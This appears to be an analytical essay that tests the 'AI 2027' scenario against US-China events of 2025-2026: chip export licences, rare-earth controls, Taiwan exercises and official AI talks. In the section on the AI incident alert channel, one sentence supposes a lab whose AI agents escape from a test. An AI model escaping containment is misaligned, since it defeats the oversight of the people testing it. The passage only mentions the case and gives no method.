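The evidence linking the H20 to the trade talks comes from statements by two cabinet members. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chip in the trade deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. They may have wanted to make an unpopular decision look like a good trade, but they were in a position to know whether the chip was part of the deal.

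The link between the truce and the H200 approval is only an inference. The White House's list of promises doesn't mention the H20, the H200 or licences for AI chips. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Nvidia's Blackwells, and he approved the H200 less than six weeks later. He may have been rewarding China for the truce, but Nvidia had also lobbied him for months. Beijing then held the chips at its border, which suggests it hadn't bargained hard for them.

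### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The two leaders set up a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which presumably exclude advanced chips. China also agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year.

Xi came to Washington in September. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the governments agreed to extend the truce and arranged reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, found little sign of progress on the main disputes.

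On 9 November, a day before its pause on the October 2025 rare earth rules ran out, China extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A week later the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

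China did not immediately retaliate by restricting metal exports. On 24 November it also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, until 27 January 2027. Both Chinese suspensions therefore end before mid-February, when data centers that already serve Chinese companies will need American licences. Beijing could use the expiry dates to press for changes to the rental rule. The extensions may also be short simply because the two governments had not finished their tariff deal and expected the leaders to return to it in Miami in mid-December.

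### Taiwan

AI 2027 predicts that by mid-2026 some Party members will be discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan as a way to remove the West's advantage in chips. Some members are almost certainly discussing military action against Taiwan, because China's armed forces have planned for a war over the island for decades. The prediction is interesting only if AI chips have become a reason for such a war, and nobody outside the Party can check that because the discussions are private.

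China's public actions don't show that motive. Its military held large exercises around Taiwan on 1 and 2 April 2025, just before the scenario came out. It held more on 29 and 30 December, when it practised blockading the main ports. It described both exercises as warnings against Taiwanese independence and foreign interference. The December exercise came after the announcement of more than $11 billion in American arms sales to Taiwan.

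Taiwan came up repeatedly in the leaders' talks. Xi reportedly warned Trump in May 2026 that mishandling the issue could lead to a direct confrontation. Trump then said he was reconsidering an arms package for Taiwan and called it a negotiating chip. The White House left Taiwan out of its account of the visit, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* points out. In November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Trump as saying the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". American officials had said this for years, but the State Department had removed the wording from its website in February 2025, so Beijing had reason to publicize Trump's statement. Xinhua reports Xi's remarks on AI and on Taiwan one after the other without connecting them.

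A blockade would also be a slow way to overcome the American lead in compute. If the American and Chinese shares in Epoch AI's customs data applied to the world's 32M H100e in mid-2026, and no new chips left Taiwan after that:

*American lead: 32M × (72% − 10%) ≈ 20M H100e*

*Time for China to catch up at 0.9M H100e a year: 20M ÷ 0.9M ≈ 22 years*

China would have to increase production about tenfold to catch up in two years, and it would probably lose its supply of the foreign memory used in many of its own chips. A blockade makes more sense as a way to keep the American lead from growing. That could appeal to Chinese leaders if they expected AGI within a few years, but Beijing's chip policy in 2026 suggests that they were in less of a hurry.

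American dependence on Taiwan is falling slowly. TSMC has made chips in Arizona since late 2024 and plans to spend $165 billion there. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. But Taiwan still packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so a blockade would stop most of the supply even if the chips were fabricated in Arizona. AI 2027 assumes that TSMC will still supply more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and the evidence so far is consistent with that.

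In the scenario, both countries reposition military assets around Taiwan in February 2027, after China steals an AI model and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. That date has not arrived. In September 2026 the two militaries were planning a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to Xinhua.

### Official talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

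In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A few days later, Trump and Xi approved a communication channel and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announced that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's list of results refers to an AI dialogue.

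*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. For instance, an American lab whose agents escape from a test might not want its government to tell Beijing how they escaped.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The next exchange was due that month, but Xinhua didn't mention one in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two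 countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

AI 2027 predicts that Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty will lead nowhere in August 2027. It is too early to test this, but official contact has already gone further than the scenario suggests, and the alert system was an American proposal. None of the agreements limits what either country may build. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards in September while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The scenario's American officials reason similarly when they prefer increasing their lead to negotiating a treaty.

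### Rivalry and dependence

The best evidence that rivalry has hardened as AI 2027 predicted comes from the autumn of 2026, when tensions over AI grew despite friendly relations between the two leaders. Two weeks before Xi's state visit, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. BIS restricted rented chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and blacklisted Megaspeed four days after it. Bessent argued that American labs had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Similar security reasoning leads the White House to tighten controls in the scenario.

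The main evidence for mutual dependence comes from 2025, when each government showed that it could disrupt the other's industry and both then backed down. Washington gave up the affiliates rule and its ban on chip-design software, even though officials had justified both on security grounds. Both governments again avoided a full break in November 2026, when China left its metal controls suspended and the United States left the H200 licences in force. Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk" its economic relationship with China, not decouple from it.

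Dependence explains the loosening of 2025 better than AI 2027 does, because the scenario gives Washington no reason to relax its controls while AI is improving. Dependence explains the restrictions of November 2026 less well. Washington may have judged that China would not abandon the truce because of restrictions on rented chips, or it may have begun to care more about AI than about magnets.

Both countries are also trying to depend less on each other. China is building up Huawei, and the United States is paying for its own supply of magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, which plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. American manufacturers will therefore probably still need Chinese rare earths in August 2027. AI 2027 has the White House tighten chip controls that month without having to consider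 what China might withhold.
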